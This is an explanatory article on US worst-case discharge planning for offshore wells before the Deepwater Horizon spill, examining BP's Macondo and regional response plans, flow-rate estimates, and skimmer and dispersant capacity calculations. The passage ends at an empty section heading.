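# Worst-case discharge planning for offshore drilling before Deepwater Horizon

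## Offshore wells, blowouts and the spill plans the law required

Worst-case discharge planning means estimating the largest oil spill that an offshore well, platform or pipeline might cause, and arranging in advance to deal with it. In United States waters, the company responsible for the well, known as the operator, calculates the volume of this spill, called the worst-case discharge, using a formula in the regulations. The operator also writes an oil spill response plan, which must prepare for a spill of that size, and files it with a federal agency for approval.

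The best-known case is BP's Macondo well, which blew out under the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon on 20 April 2010, 48 miles from shore in the Gulf of Mexico. BP had an approved response plan. The plan's worst-case figure was larger than the actual daily flow, and the equipment it listed could, on paper, handle more than that figure. The oil still flowed for 87 days, and the response recovered little of it.

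### Drilling a deepwater well

Macondo was an exploratory well, drilled to find out whether the rock held oil. BP planned to use it for production if it found oil. The *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011) from the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, the presidential inquiry into the spill, explains how crews drill such a well.

A floating rig moves into position over the site. The Deepwater Horizon stayed in place using satellite positioning and eight thrusters. The crew sinks a wide steel pipe into the soft seabed, with a fitting called the wellhead welded to its top, then drills deeper and lines the hole with narrower steel pipe, called casing. They pump cement around the casing to bond it to the rock. Next they lower the blowout preventer, a stack of large valves, onto the wellhead and connect it to the rig with a long pipe called the riser. From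 then on, everything that enters the well passes through the riser and the preventer. Macondo's preventer was more than five stories tall and sat under about 5,000 feet of water.

The crew now drills with mud, an engineered fluid much denser than water. Pumps push it down the drill pipe and out through holes in the bit, and it flows back up the gap around the pipe, carrying crushed rock with it. The mud's weight also holds back the oil. Fluids in the rock push into the hole with a force called pore pressure, and the column of mud pushes the other way. If the mud is too light, oil and gas enter the well, which drillers call a kick. If it is too heavy, it cracks the rock and drains away.

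Drillers therefore have to keep the mud's weight between two limits, both of which shift as the well gets deeper. Eventually no single weight suits the whole open hole, so the crew stops drilling, cements in another length of casing and continues with a smaller bit. The gap between the limits was narrow at Macondo, according to the National Academies' *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012). BP used nine sets of casing instead of the planned eight, and the National Academies put the final depth at 18,360 feet, shallower than BP had intended.

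The pressure at the bottom of a column of fluid, in pounds per square inch, is about 0.052 times the fluid's density in pounds per gallon times the column's depth in feet. Many deepwater reservoirs have pressures that only a fluid of more than 12 pounds per gallon could balance. At 18,000 feet, a 12-pound fluid exerts about 11,200 pounds per square inch, while seawater, at 8.6 pounds per gallon, exerts only about 8,000. If seawater replaces all the mud, the other 3,200 must be held back by cement, a plug or the blowout preventer.

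A blowout is an uncontrolled flow of oil or gas from a well, and it usually starts as a kick that nobody stopped in time. A quick response matters because gas expands as it rises. The chief counsel estimated that ten barrels of gas at 5,000 feet could expand to more than a thousand at the surface. The last resort is the blowout preventer's blind shear ram, a pair of blades that cut the drill pipe and seal the hole. The preventer's rams take 40 seconds to a minute to close, and the blades cannot cut through the thick joints where two lengths of pipe meet.

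Deepwater wells also produce more oil, commonly over 10,000 barrels a day (a barrel is 42 US gallons), compared with a few thousand for a good shallow-water well. Companies need such high flows to justify the cost of drilling so deep, but these flows also make a blowout a much bigger spill.

### The accident

By April 2010 BP had found oil at Macondo, and the crew was closing the well temporarily so that BP could produce from it later. On 19 April BP and its contractor Halliburton pumped cement to the bottom of the well, but it failed to seal the well. The next day rig personnel ran a pressure test that showed a leak, misread the result, and kept replacing drilling mud with seawater. The National Commission's chief counsel found that the fluid in the well stopped balancing the pressure in the reservoir at about 8:50 p.m. Oil and gas had already passed the blowout preventer when the crew tried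 to close it, and the first explosion came within ten minutes of the crew's first response. Eleven of the 126 people on board died. The rig sank two days later, the preventer did not seal the well, and more than four million barrels escaped before engineers stopped the flow on 15 July.

### What responders can do with spilled oil

Stopping or capturing the flow at the well is called source control. Once oil is on the water, responders have a few tools. Boom is a floating barrier that contains oil or keeps it off a shoreline. A skimmer lifts oil from the surface into a tank. Dispersant is a chemical that breaks a slick into small droplets, which then mix into the water below. In controlled burning, crews gather oil inside fire-resistant boom and set it alight.

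Skimming recovers spilled oil, while burning destroys it and dispersant moves it from the surface into the water below. Most operators don't own enough equipment for a large spill, so they contract with spill removal organizations, which keep skimmers, boom and dispersant ready for several clients at once.

### The Oil Pollution Act

The legal duty to plan for spills came out of the Exxon Valdez accident. On 24 March 1989 the tanker ran onto a reef in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and spilled about 11 million gallons (260,000 barrels) of crude oil. The area had a response plan, but equipment reached the ship late and there was far too little of it. Congress concluded that anyone who handles oil in bulk should arrange for people and machinery before a spill, at their own expense, and passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990.

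Section 4202 of the Act amended the main federal water pollution statute, and federal regulators still draw their authority over response plans from it, according to *Preparedness Activities*, published by the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), which was created later. Owners and operators of tankers and oil facilities had to plan for a worst-case discharge "to the maximum extent practicable". Under the offshore rules, that phrase means within the limits of available technology and of what personnel can physically do in bad weather, excluding hurricanes.

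Congress passed the 1990 Act with the Exxon Valdez tanker spill fresh in mind. A tanker is in one respect easy to plan for, because it can spill no more than its cargo. A blown-out well keeps releasing oil until someone stops it, which may mean working a mile under water. The National Incident Commander, who led the federal response in 2010, thought the job at Macondo had more in common with rescuing Apollo 13 than with responding to the Exxon Valdez. The Coast Guard found that the system built on the Act dealt effectively with about 1,500 incidents a year, but that planning for an uncontrolled release from offshore drilling was deficient.

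### What an operator had to file

The Minerals Management Service (MMS), the Interior Department agency that also leased out the seabed, was responsible for writing and enforcing the detailed rules offshore. It published them in 1997 as Part 254 of Title 30 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The current text, in the eCFR's *Oil-Spill Response Requirements for Facilities Located Seaward of the Coast Line* (2011), has BSEE in place of the MMS and some additions for the Arctic.

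Under these rules an operator must show that it can respond "quickly and effectively" to any discharge from its facility, a term that includes a working drilling rig. The agency must approve the plan before the operator may use the facility, but an operator can work for up to two years while its plan is under review if it certifies in writing that it can respond to a worst-case discharge and has secured the necessary people and equipment.

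The plans follow a fixed format. The core is an emergency response action plan, in which the operator names a person with full authority to start the cleanup and a management team on call around the clock. The operator also explains how it will track the oil, which shorelines it will protect and where it will store the oil it recovers. Appendices cover the equipment inventory, contracts, the worst-case discharge scenario, dispersant use, burning, and training and drills.

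An operator with many wells can file one regional response plan covering all its leases and facilities in a region, rather than a plan for each well. With the agency's consent, it can also group those leases and facilities when working out worst-case scenarios and quantities of equipment. BP covered its more than 500 lease blocks in the Gulf of Mexico with one regional plan, so there was no response plan specific to Macondo.

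For Macondo, BP wrote an exploration plan, a separate filing that describes the wells an operator wants to drill and may rely on a regional plan already approved. BP filed it in February 2009, proposing two wells in 4,992 feet of water, each 20,600 feet deep and each taking 100 days. The MMS approved the plan in early April 2009 and a slightly revised version on 21 April, according to the National Commission's chief counsel. (The National Academies date these approvals to 2008, which appears to be an error, since BP had not yet filed the plan.) The MMS issued a permit to drill the first well in May 2009.

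The government's own spill plans include area contingency plans, public documents prepared under the water pollution statute that each cover spill response along a particular stretch of coast. Above them is the National Contingency Plan, the framework for federal action. The *Deepwater Horizon ISPR Final Report*, a Coast Guard review of preparedness, records that the Secretary of Homeland Security declared Macondo a spill of national significance under this framework on 29 April 2010, nine days after the explosion. An operator's response plan has to be consistent with the national plan and the relevant area plan. It may cite them instead of repeating them, so part of what an operator relies on can be outside its own document.

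### BP's regional plan

BP's *Regional Oil Spill Response Plan* (2009), which runs to about 580 pages, was the version in force when the Macondo well blew out. BP first issued the plan in December 2000, revised it on 30 June 2009 and scheduled the next review for June 2011. The Macondo exploration plan was approved in April 2009, more than two months before the June revision, so BP must have been relying on an earlier version at the time.

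The copyright line in BP's spill plan names The Response Group, a Houston contractor that the plan also lists as BP's main source of predictions about where spilled oil would drift. Much of the plan consists of notification charts, telephone numbers, equipment locations and blank forms. It opens with a 116-page "Quick Guide" for the person in charge when a spill begins. The worst-case discharge calculations and the equipment to meet them are in an appendix.

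The Quick Guide includes a method for estimating the size of a spill from the air. An observer measures the slick, judges its color and multiplies the area by a standard quantity for that color, from 25 gallons per square mile for a barely visible film up to 1,332 for a dark one. By that table, ten square miles of solid dark slick hold about 317 barrels, and one day's output from a well flowing at 10,000 barrels a day would cover some 315 square miles at that thickness. Oil from a large spill lies much thicker than this near the source, and BP's guide cautions that nobody can judge thickness by eye beyond about a quarter of a millimeter. The table works reasonably well for the small spills that make up most of the work, but it would have been little help in measuring Macondo.

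### From the MMS to the Marine Minerals Administration

The Interior Department created the MMS in 1982 to manage offshore energy and minerals. The same agency leased tracts to oil companies, collected the revenue and regulated the drilling. The department began breaking it up in May 2010, while the well was still flowing. Its successor, the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, Regulation and Enforcement, handled both leasing and safety until 2011, when the department separated them. The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management took over leasing and environmental review, and BSEE took over safety and enforcement, including the review of response plans. Revenue collection went to a third office.

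In 2026 the department reversed much of this. The Department of the Interior (2026) announced on 3 April that it would combine the two bureaus, and on 10 July the Secretary signed the department's order, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*. The new agency takes over all the functions of both. Revenue collection stays separate, so the order does not fully restore the MMS, but leasing and safety are again under one director. By October the new name was appearing in press releases on BSEE's website, such as *MMA Monitors Gulf of America Oil and Gas Activities*.

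The department argues in its defense that reviews of the disaster blamed the companies' operations, not the way the MMS was organized. Leading Democrats on the responsible congressional committees disagree. *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization* (Northey and Stevenson, 2026) reported that they asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, to examine whether the merger removes the "firewall" between developing resources and policing safety. The chief counsel traced the technical failures to management errors by the companies, but he also found that MMS regulations left many of the key risks behind the blowout unaddressed. The department's account is therefore a bit too favorable to the old agency.

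The merger does not change the planning rules, because the order keeps all existing regulations in force. BSEE had been trying to update Part 254 since shortly after its creation. Miller (2026), an official in its spill preparedness division, still listed a proposed rule in a March presentation. By May the proposal had stalled inside the department, according to GAO's *Offshore Oil and Gas*, and operators were still filing their response plans under regulations published in 1997.

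## The worst-case discharge figure and how it was calculated

The formulas for a worst-case discharge are in section 254.47 of the MMS rules. In the original text, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Determining the volume of oil of your worst case discharge scenario* (1997), there is one for each kind of facility:

- For a production platform, the operator adds up the capacity of all oil tanks and flow lines, the oil that would leak from a break in any connected pipeline, and one day's flow from an uncontrolled blowout of the highest-capacity well.
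- For a drilling operation, exploratory or otherwise, the operator takes one day's flow from an uncontrolled blowout.
- For a pipeline, the operator adds the time needed to detect a leak to the time needed to shut the line, multiplies by the highest flow rate measured in the past year, and adds the oil that would drain out afterwards.

Suppose a pipeline carries 48,000 barrels a day, or 2,000 an hour. If the operator needs an hour to notice a leak and half an hour to close the line, 3,000 barrels escape before the line is shut. If another 5,000 then drain from the broken pipe, the worst-case discharge is 8,000 barrels.

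The daily flow from a well is harder to work out. The rule lists factors to consider but gives no equation. For a platform, the factors are the reservoir, the sizes of the casing and tubing, and the record of past production and pressure. An exploratory well has no such record, so an operator that knows nothing about the reservoir must use a similar one from the area and explain the choice.

Reservoir engineers often start from the productivity index, the number of barrels a day that a well yields for each pound per square inch of difference between the pressure in the reservoir and the pressure at the bottom of the well:

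flow = productivity index × (reservoir pressure − pressure at the bottom of the well)

With a productivity index of 50 and a pressure difference of 5,000 pounds per square inch between the reservoir and the wellbore, a well would flow at 250,000 barrels a day. The index depends on the thickness of the oil-bearing rock and how easily oil moves through it, so engineers can only make an educated guess at the index before drilling.

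Both of the formulas that involve a well count a single day of flow, so the worst-case discharge of a well does not forecast the total spill. The operator must also discuss how it would respond if the well flowed for 30 days, but it never has to multiply the daily figure by 30. The current rule, *What information must I include in the “Worst case discharge scenario” appendix?* in the eCFR, requires the operator to show how it will cope with the initial volume on arrival and then "support operations for a blowout lasting 30 days".

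The Interior Department uses a different multiple when it requires offshore companies to prove that they can pay for a spill. For that purpose, a well's worst case is four times the first 24 hours' flow, according to the rule as reproduced by the legal website FindLaw. The same well can therefore have a larger worst-case figure for financial purposes than for planning cleanup equipment such as skimmers.

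### BP's three scenarios

In an appendix to its regional plan, BP calculated worst-case discharges for a facility within ten miles of shore, a facility farther out, and an exploratory well.

The near-shore case was a break in a pipeline at SP 89, a block 9.5 miles from land. BP ran two models, one from the Department of Transportation and one from the MMS, got results within 15 percent of each other, and took the higher, 28,033 barrels. BP's table attributes all of this to oil draining from the broken pipe, with no separate line for oil lost before shutdown. The table's "maximum oil flow rate" of 0.9 barrels per foot is actually the volume of oil in a foot of pipe, if the pipe is about 30 inches wide.

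For the case farther out, BP chose Thunder Horse, its production platform 68 miles from shore. The sum follows the platform formula:

21,400 (tanks) + 2,000 (flow lines) + 13,000 (pipeline break) + 141,000 (one day's flow) = 177,400 barrels

BP's summary of the regulation, at the start of the appendix, does not match its calculation. The summary described the last item as the daily volume from a blowout of the highest-capacity well "flowing for 30 days". Taken literally, that would mean adding 30 days at 141,000 barrels a day, for a total of about 4.27 million barrels. BP correctly added only one day. The summary was wrong because it combined two separate sentences of the regulation, the one with the formula and the one about the 30-day discussion.

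The slip may have helped to confuse later readers about the 177,400-barrel figure, which is mostly one day's production at a different site, plus the contents of some tanks and pipes that Macondo did not have. Commentators have compared it with the whole Macondo spill, as if BP had promised that no more than this could escape.

The third scenario, an exploratory well planned in block MC 462, 33 miles from shore, is the one that resembles Macondo. BP put the well's worst-case discharge at 250,000 barrels a day, based on the expected thickness of the reservoir and the historical productivity index for rock of the same age. BP's summary of the case names these inputs but doesn't give their values. It also says the calculations used formulas defined by MMS regulations, but for an exploratory well the regulations only list factors to consider.

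BP then used a computer model to estimate that 25 percent of the oil at SP 89, 15 percent at Thunder Horse and 5 percent at MC 462 would evaporate or disperse naturally within 12 hours. In the largest case, MC 462, that would leave 237,500 of 250,000 barrels on the water. BP listed skimmers and storage for a one-day spill of the full 250,000 barrels.

### The figure for Macondo

BP's *Initial Exploration Plan Mississippi Canyon Block 252* (2009) estimated a worst-case discharge of 162,000 barrels a day from an uncontrolled blowout at Macondo. The plan listed this figure alongside the exploratory-well scenario from BP's regional plan, which was 300,000 barrels a day from a well in another block.

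BP needed the comparison for its certification. It wrote that it could respond to the worst case in its approved regional plan, that the Macondo figure did not replace that worst case, and that it could therefore respond to a worst-case discharge at Macondo "to the maximum extent practicable". The reasoning is that a company ready for 300,000 barrels a day is ready for 162,000. Nobody had shown that BP could deal with 300,000. That figure was the size of a hypothetical spill in a plan the MMS had approved, and people later came to describe it as the amount BP said it could handle.

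The figure of 300,000 barrels a day comes from the version of the regional plan that the MMS approved on 14 November 2008. The June 2009 revision based its exploratory scenario on a different well, at MC 462, with a discharge of 250,000 barrels a day.

No one checked the comparison very carefully either. Just above the table, BP wrote that the Macondo wells were within ten miles of the coast, and promised a near-shore scenario for that reason. In the table it gave the distance as 49 miles, and in a later section on supply bases it put the nearest Louisiana shoreline about 190 miles away.

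The public copy of the exploration plan gives no calculation for the 162,000 figure. BP wrote that a blowout scenario was "not required", and said the same of a spill response discussion and a spill model. Unredacted's *The Deepwater Horizon* (2010), an early May post on the National Security Archive's blog, took this as a sign of BP's "relaxed and errant view" of the danger. That criticism is only partly fair, because the MMS had excused Gulf operators from supplying some of this information since 2003, and BP was describing the agency's policy accurately. However, BP itself made the forecast of "no significant adverse impacts" on beaches, which the post also quotes.

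### How much oil came out

The government settled on its estimate two weeks after the well stopped flowing. In the Department of the Interior's *U.S. Scientific Teams Refine Estimates of Oil Flow from BP's Well*, federal and independent scientists estimated that as the reservoir lost pressure, the flow fell from 62,000 barrels a day at the start to 53,000 just before engineers closed the well. They estimated a total of 4.9 million barrels, give or take 10 percent. BP captured about 800,000 of these at the well before they could enter the Gulf.

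Later work has mostly agreed. The team's final report kept the same numbers, according to the Department of the Interior's *Scientific Teams Complete Peer-Reviewed Assessment of Oil Flow Rate Methodologies*. *Review of flow rate estimates of the Deepwater Horizon oil spill* (2012) found support for 50,000 to 70,000 barrels a day and a total of about 5.0 million barrels. The exception is the federal court that heard the case against BP, which in 2015 reached a lower figure for the oil that entered the sea. *LLOG Eyes Macondo Block Well*, in the trade journal E&P, gives the court's figure as more than three million barrels, compared with about 4.1 million by the government's numbers.

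The table compares the figures. Its last column multiplies each daily flow by 30, a calculation the regulations did not require BP to make.

| Figure | Where it comes from | What it measures | 30 days at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28,033 barrels | Regional plan, June 2009 | A pipeline break at SP 89 | Does not apply |
| 177,400 barrels | Regional plan, June 2009 | Thunder Horse: tanks, pipes and one day's flow | About 4.27 million barrels |
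| 250,000 barrels a day | Regional plan, June 2009 | Exploratory well at MC 462 | 7.5 million barrels |
| 300,000 barrels a day | Regional plan approved in November 2008 | Exploratory well in another block | 9 million barrels |
| 162,000 barrels a day | Macondo exploration plan | Macondo, before drilling | 4.86 million barrels |
| 62,000 falling to 53,000 barrels a day | Government estimate, August 2010 | Macondo, as it happened | About 1.8 million barrels |

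On paper, BP had planned for a worse spill than the one that happened, so an underestimate does not explain the problems with the response. The MC 462 well would have released oil at more than four times Macondo's rate, spilling one and a half times as much in 30 days as Macondo did in 87. Even the figure of 162,000 barrels a day was far above Macondo's actual rate, although 30 days at that rate comes, by coincidence, almost exactly to the government's total for the spill.

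### The low estimates of April and May

The public heard much smaller numbers at first. On 22 April the Coast Guard told reporters that the rig was leaking 8,000 barrels a day. The next day Rear Admiral Mary Landry, then the senior federal official at the scene, said that no oil was coming from the wellhead or the riser, although no one had yet inspected the riser. Over the next 24 hours, remotely operated vehicles followed the riser along the seabed and found two leaks, one at a kink above the blowout preventer and a larger one at the broken end. The official estimate became 1,000 barrels a day.

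*The Amount and Fate of the Oil*, a National Commission staff paper drafted in October 2010, says that figure apparently came from BP with no supporting documents. The replacement came from a scientist at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), who emailed an unsolicited one-page note to Landry's scientific adviser on 26 April. The scientist had watched the oil leaving the end of the riser and assumed an opening 40 centimeters across, a speed of 15 centimeters a second, and a mixture that was half oil.

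The opening has an area of about 0.126 square meters, so about 1,630 cubic meters, or roughly 10,200 barrels, pass through it in a day. Half of that is about 5,100 barrels of oil. In the same note, the scientist wrote that the speed might be anywhere from 7 to 30 centimeters a second, and the top of that range would double the result. The estimate also left out the leak at the kink.

The scientist called the figure very rough and mainly wanted to warn officials that 1,000 barrels a day was several times too low. Landry announced an estimate of 5,000 barrels a day on 28 April, and it remained the official figure for a month.

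Outside scientists came much closer to the actual flow. On 1 May Ian MacDonald, an oceanographer at Florida State University, estimated 26,500 barrels a day by applying an established protocol to the color of the slick on a Coast Guard map. BP provided better data on 12 May, when it released 30 seconds of video of the broken riser, and within a day at least three scientists had produced estimates. Steven Wereley, a mechanical engineer at Purdue University, tracked billows in the plume from frame to frame and calculated that about 72,000 barrels a day of oil and gas were leaving the pipe. Timothy Crone, a marine geophysicist at Columbia University, used a related technique and estimated 50,000 to 100,000. BP replied that there was no way to estimate the flow accurately. After BP released video of the kink, Wereley added about 25,000 barrels a day for that leak, took half the total as oil,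 and told Congress that the well was losing roughly 50,000 barrels a day.

The government set up its own Flow Rate Technical Group on 19 May and recruited Wereley, among others. The group's first estimates, published on 27 May, were still too low. They gave a range of 12,000 to 19,000 barrels a day, though the team studying the video said rates up to 25,000 were also possible. That 25,000 was the highest of the team members' estimates of the minimum flow. A few members had also estimated maximums, several of them above 50,000, but the group left these out because it did not consider them reliable.

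A team from the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution took sonar and acoustic measurements at the leaks on 31 May, and its result was consistent with the eventual estimate. Officials released it on 10 June in cubic meters per second, which seems to be why the press ignored it. On 13 June, at the request of the Energy Secretary's team, BP placed a pressure sensor in the containment cap over the well. Two days later, the official range rose to 35,000 to 60,000 barrels a day.

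The responders said the low official estimates did not weaken the response. They consistently told the commission's staff that they had ignored those estimates and sized the effort to a worst case. Some evidence supports this. Early on, Coast Guard personnel asked BP and the MMS for the worst-case discharge, and both gave the exploration plan's figure of 162,000 barrels a day. On 23 April a new worst case of 64,000 to 110,000 appeared in a Coast Guard situation report and on a whiteboard in NOAA's Seattle office. By early May BP had lowered it to 60,000. These numbers were reasonable. The office of Congressman Markey (2010), who was investigating the spill, called the government's August estimate "shockingly close" to BP's early worst case.

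The evidence is still mostly the responders' own account, which the staff had not finished checking. The staff thought the low estimates might have hindered the work at the wellhead, but left that question to a later paper. They were more critical of officials for repeatedly assuring the public that they were preparing for a worst case while refusing to say what it was. The staff were told that the White House budget office had refused NOAA's request to publish some of its worst-case models.

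The filed figure was of little use to the responders. They asked for it, but a senior Coast Guard official told the staff that the Coast Guard had not found 162,000 barrels a day credible. The figure may have been so far from the real flow partly because a drilling-stage estimate has to allow for an open hole, while the oil at Macondo had to push through a damaged blowout preventer. In an internal document it gave to Congress, BP estimated a maximum of 60,000 barrels a day with the preventer and wellhead in place, and about 100,000 if they were removed.

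### A rate without a duration

A daily rate is a sensible thing to plan for if crews can keep up with it. The oil left in the water after a blowout is roughly

(daily flow − oil removed each day) × number of days

If crews remove each day's oil as it arrives, the first bracket is zero, and an 87-day spill is like a one-day spill repeated 87 times. Equipment sized for one day's oil is then enough, as long as the people and machines can keep working. A requirement to discuss 30 days of operations covers that condition reasonably well.

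Once oil escapes faster than responders can remove it, the number of days the well flows matters as much as the rate. A well flowing at 250,000 barrels a day releases 500,000 barrels if it is shut in after two days. Macondo flowed at less than a quarter of that rate but released nearly ten times as much oil because it flowed for much longer.

When the MMS wrote the rules, it already had an example of a blowout that lasted much longer than thirty days. The Ixtoc I well blew out in the Mexican part of the Gulf in June 1979 and flowed for 290 days. *Worst Case Discharge Analysis (Volume I)*, a study for BSEE by Buchholz, Krieger and colleagues (2016), gives its average rate as between 11,400 and 35,000 barrels a day, which is low compared with any of BP's figures for a well. The total was between 3.3 million and 10.2 million barrels, so the spill may have been twice the size of Macondo.

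A worst case ought to cover blowouts that last more than five days, although any duration the rule set would be somewhat arbitrary and most blowouts are short. In the international data that Buchholz and colleagues tabulate, about 65 percent ended within five days, but 31 percent lasted longer. For deep exploratory drilling, 39 percent lasted longer.

The MMS could have included duration in the formula for wells, as it did for pipelines. A pipeline operator has to estimate how long it will take to notice a leak and close the line, then multiply the flow by that time. For a well, the operator assumes that every barrier has failed but counts only one day of flow. If the MMS had treated wells like pipelines, BP would have had to state how long it would need to stop a blowout at Macondo. At 162,000 barrels a day for the 87 days it took, the worst case would have been about 14 million barrels.

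The drilling formula also leaves out water depth, so a well under 50 feet of water and a well under 5,000 feet can have the same worst-case volume. Deeper water makes a blowout harder to reach and affects where the oil goes. *Review of flow rate estimates of the Deepwater Horizon oil spill* concluded that just over two million barrels of Macondo's oil stayed in the deep sea, where skimmers and booms could not reach it.

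BP's figures assumed a severe discharge rate, but they still described an easier problem than Macondo because the formula left out the difficulty of stopping the well, which is also part of a worst case.

### Documented calculations and longer scenarios

On 18 June 2010, while Macondo was still flowing, the agency that had just replaced the MMS required operators to supply some of the missing information. Its notice, *Information Requirements for Exploration Plans, Development and Production Plans* (2010), usually cited as NTL 2010-N06, ended the exemptions under which BP had left out a blowout scenario.

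Under the notice, an operator had to estimate the flow rate, total volume and maximum duration of a potential blowout. It had to discuss whether the well might "bridge over" (plug naturally with rock and debris) and how long it would take to hire a rig, move it to the site and drill a relief well, a second well that intercepts the first so that crews can seal it. It also had to show how it calculated the daily rate, including the reservoir properties it assumed and its reasons for choosing any comparison reservoir. This applied both to the proposed well and to the scenario from the regional plan. A table of figures without supporting calculations, like BP's listing of 162,000 next to 300,000, was no longer sufficient.

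Interior Secretary Ken Salazar called this "basic information that applicants should be able to provide" in the Department of the Interior's *Interior Issues Directive Strengthening Blowout Prevention Requirements for Offshore Oil and Gas*. A 2015 notice from the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM) replaced the 2010 notice. BOEM's *Worst Case Discharge Determination* now defines the figure for drilling as the daily flow from all producible reservoirs into the open hole, and makes each regional office responsible for verifying it.

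When the operator LLOG later filed a plan to drill into the same block as Macondo, it estimated that a worst-case blowout would last 109 days and release 2.23 million barrels, according to E&P. That is an average of about 20,500 barrels a day. BP had never had to file a duration or a total for the Macondo well. The notices apply to exploration and development plans, but the formula for the response plan, which determines how much cleanup equipment an operator must have, still counts one day of flow.

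Buchholz and colleagues modeled longer blowouts at nine hypothetical wells, six in the Gulf, one off California and two in the Arctic. They based the flow rates and durations on response plans for nearby sites. They assumed each well would flow until a relief well was finished, with no cleanup. One model simulated the plume of oil and gas rising from the seabed. Another simulated the oil's drift under many combinations of wind and current to estimate how likely it was to reach a given stretch of water or coast.

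The largest case, in the Mississippi Canyon area, was a flow of 449,000 barrels a day for 182 days. That comes to 81.7 million barrels, nearly 17 times the government's total for Macondo. The 81.7 million figure is probably too high because it assumes a constant rate for six months, and Macondo's flow fell by about 15 percent in less than half that time.

The smaller cases show the effect of duration more clearly. The California well flowed at 5,200 barrels a day, but the study allowed 170 days for the relief well because there was no suitable rig on the West Coast, and the spill came to 884,000 barrels. One of the Arctic wells flowed almost five times as fast, at 25,000 barrels a day, and released 700,000 barrels in 28 days. The Arctic well is still much the worse of the two under the formula in the regulations.

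Macondo's flow rate was about average for the worst cases calculated with that formula in the central Gulf. Those in the study's sample of response plans averaged 59,690 barrels a day.

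## Recovery capacity on paper and oil actually recovered

Equipment sized for one day's oil is enough only if it can remove a day's oil every day. Operators try to show this with a measure called effective daily recovery capacity, the number of barrels a day that a skimmer counts for in a response plan. Under the current rule, the eCFR's *Calculating response equipment effective daily recovery capacities*, it is 20 percent of the manufacturer's rated throughput over 24 hours:

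effective daily recovery capacity = rated barrels per hour × 24 × 0.2

A skimmer rated at 1,000 barrels an hour counts for 4,800 barrels a day. The operator must use the daily total for all the skimmers in its plan to determine whether it has enough of them for its worst-case discharge.

The formula has not changed since 1992. BSEE's *Notice of Availability for GENWEST EDRC Study* (2014) traces it to negotiations after the Oil Pollution Act, in which federal and state officials, industry and non-governmental organizations agreed on 20 percent. The reduction is meant to account for waves, darkness, temperature, debris, and oil that has thickened or mixed with water. A fixed percentage can't reflect these conditions very well, because a skimmer that works all day in a calm sea may not work at all in a storm.

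The formula leaves out other factors, most importantly the encounter rate, which is the rate at which a skimmer reaches oil. That rate depends on the width of the path the skimmer sweeps, its speed and the thickness of the slick. The formula also omits the size of the vessel's tanks, the skill of its crew and the time it takes to reach the spill, so a skimmer four days away counts as much as one already at the dock.

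A vessel towing a boom that sweeps a path 60 feet wide at one knot covers about 365,000 square feet an hour. In oil a tenth of an inch thick, the boom meets about 540 barrels an hour, and in oil a quarter as thick, about 135. In the darkest slick in BP's guide for aerial observers, at 1,332 gallons per square mile, it would meet about 17 gallons an hour. The formula gives 4,800 barrels a day for all of these slicks.

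Regulators allowed for some of these problems in the rules for tankers. *Oil Spill Response Equipment Capabilities Analysis (Volume II)* (Buchholz, Krieger and colleagues, 2016) says the Coast Guard uses the same formula for ships but adds deadlines. For a ship carrying 100,000 barrels of heavy crude offshore, the Coast Guard assumes that half will evaporate or wash ashore. It multiplies the remaining 50,000 barrels by 1.4 because floating oil absorbs water and swells, giving 70,000 barrels to collect. Skimmers with a combined capacity of 7,000 barrels a day must arrive within 24 hours, and that capacity must rise to 11,550 within 48 hours and 14,700 within 72. BP's regional plan estimated travel times for its equipment, but the offshore rules did not require BP to count less capacity for skimmers that would arrive late.

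### BP's skimmers and tanks

BP's regional plan gave a total recovery capacity, already cut to 20 percent of rated throughput, for each of its three worst cases, along with the temporary storage that came with the equipment. The last column below shows the ratio of the two.

| Scenario | Worst-case discharge (barrels) | Recovery capacity (barrels a day) | Storage (barrels) | Hours to fill the storage at that rate |
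|---|---|---|---|---|
| SP 89 pipeline | 28,033 | 81,877 | 97,864 | 28.7 |
| Thunder Horse | 177,400 | 339,207 | 278,030 | 19.7 |
| Exploratory well at MC 462 | 250,000 | 491,721 | 299,066 | 14.6 |

For the exploratory well, BP listed skimmers that could supposedly recover almost twice the worst-case daily flow. The formula for recovery capacity counts only a fifth of a skimmer's rated throughput, so their full ratings must have added up to about 2.46 million barrels a day, or half of what Macondo released in 87 days.

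The storage tanks would fill in under 15 hours if the skimmers recovered oil at their stated rate. The skimmers would not need to work that fast, since the well would release only 250,000 barrels a day, and the tanks could hold all of the first day's oil with some room to spare. BP described the list as equipment for an "initial spill" of that size. But the rules also require an operator to support operations for a 30-day blowout. From the second day on, crews would have to unload about 250,000 barrels every day and return to the slick.

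That calculation also assumes the tanks hold nothing but oil. Skimmers pick up water too, and oil that has been at sea for a while turns into a thick emulsion called mousse. BP noted in its plan that mousse may contain only 30 percent oil. At that concentration, tanks full of mousse would have held about 90,000 barrels of oil, a little over a third of the first day's flow.

### The dispersant figures

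BP also estimated how much oil aircraft could disperse. It assumed that one gallon of dispersant treats 20 gallons of oil and works 90 percent of the time, so each gallon disperses 18:

barrels dispersed = gallons of dispersant × 20 × 0.9 ÷ 42

In the SP 89 and Thunder Horse scenarios, a DC-3 carrying 1,000 gallons and a DC-4 carrying 2,000 would each fly four or five trips a day. BP put the result at 5,486 to 6,857 barrels, but those loads give 5,143 to 6,429. A DC-3 load of 1,200 gallons reproduces BP's numbers exactly.

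The exploratory-well scenario does include the 1,200 gallons, but BP gave the DC-3 a load of "1,200 gallons to 2,000 gallons" and left out the DC-4, apparently combining the two aircraft's loads into a range. A DC-3 alone would disperse between 2,057 and 4,286 barrels, but BP printed the same 5,486 to 6,857 as in the other two scenarios.

These mistakes change the results by only a few hundred barrels in the first two scenarios, though they suggest that nobody redid the calculations for each scenario. It matters more that the totals are small. Two other aircraft, a BE-90 and a C-130A, would add 1,778 to 1,907 barrels on the first day and 6,080 to 7,600 on each later day. Even if BP's printed figures are right, all the aircraft together would disperse about 3 percent of the exploratory well's 250,000 barrels on the first day and 5 or 6 percent on later days.

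Dispersing all 250,000 barrels would take about 583,000 gallons of dispersant a day. Aircraft sprayed 972,880 gallons during the whole Macondo response, according to Buchholz and colleagues, which would have lasted less than two days at that rate. BP was therefore relying almost entirely on skimmers for its worst case.

### What the response recovered

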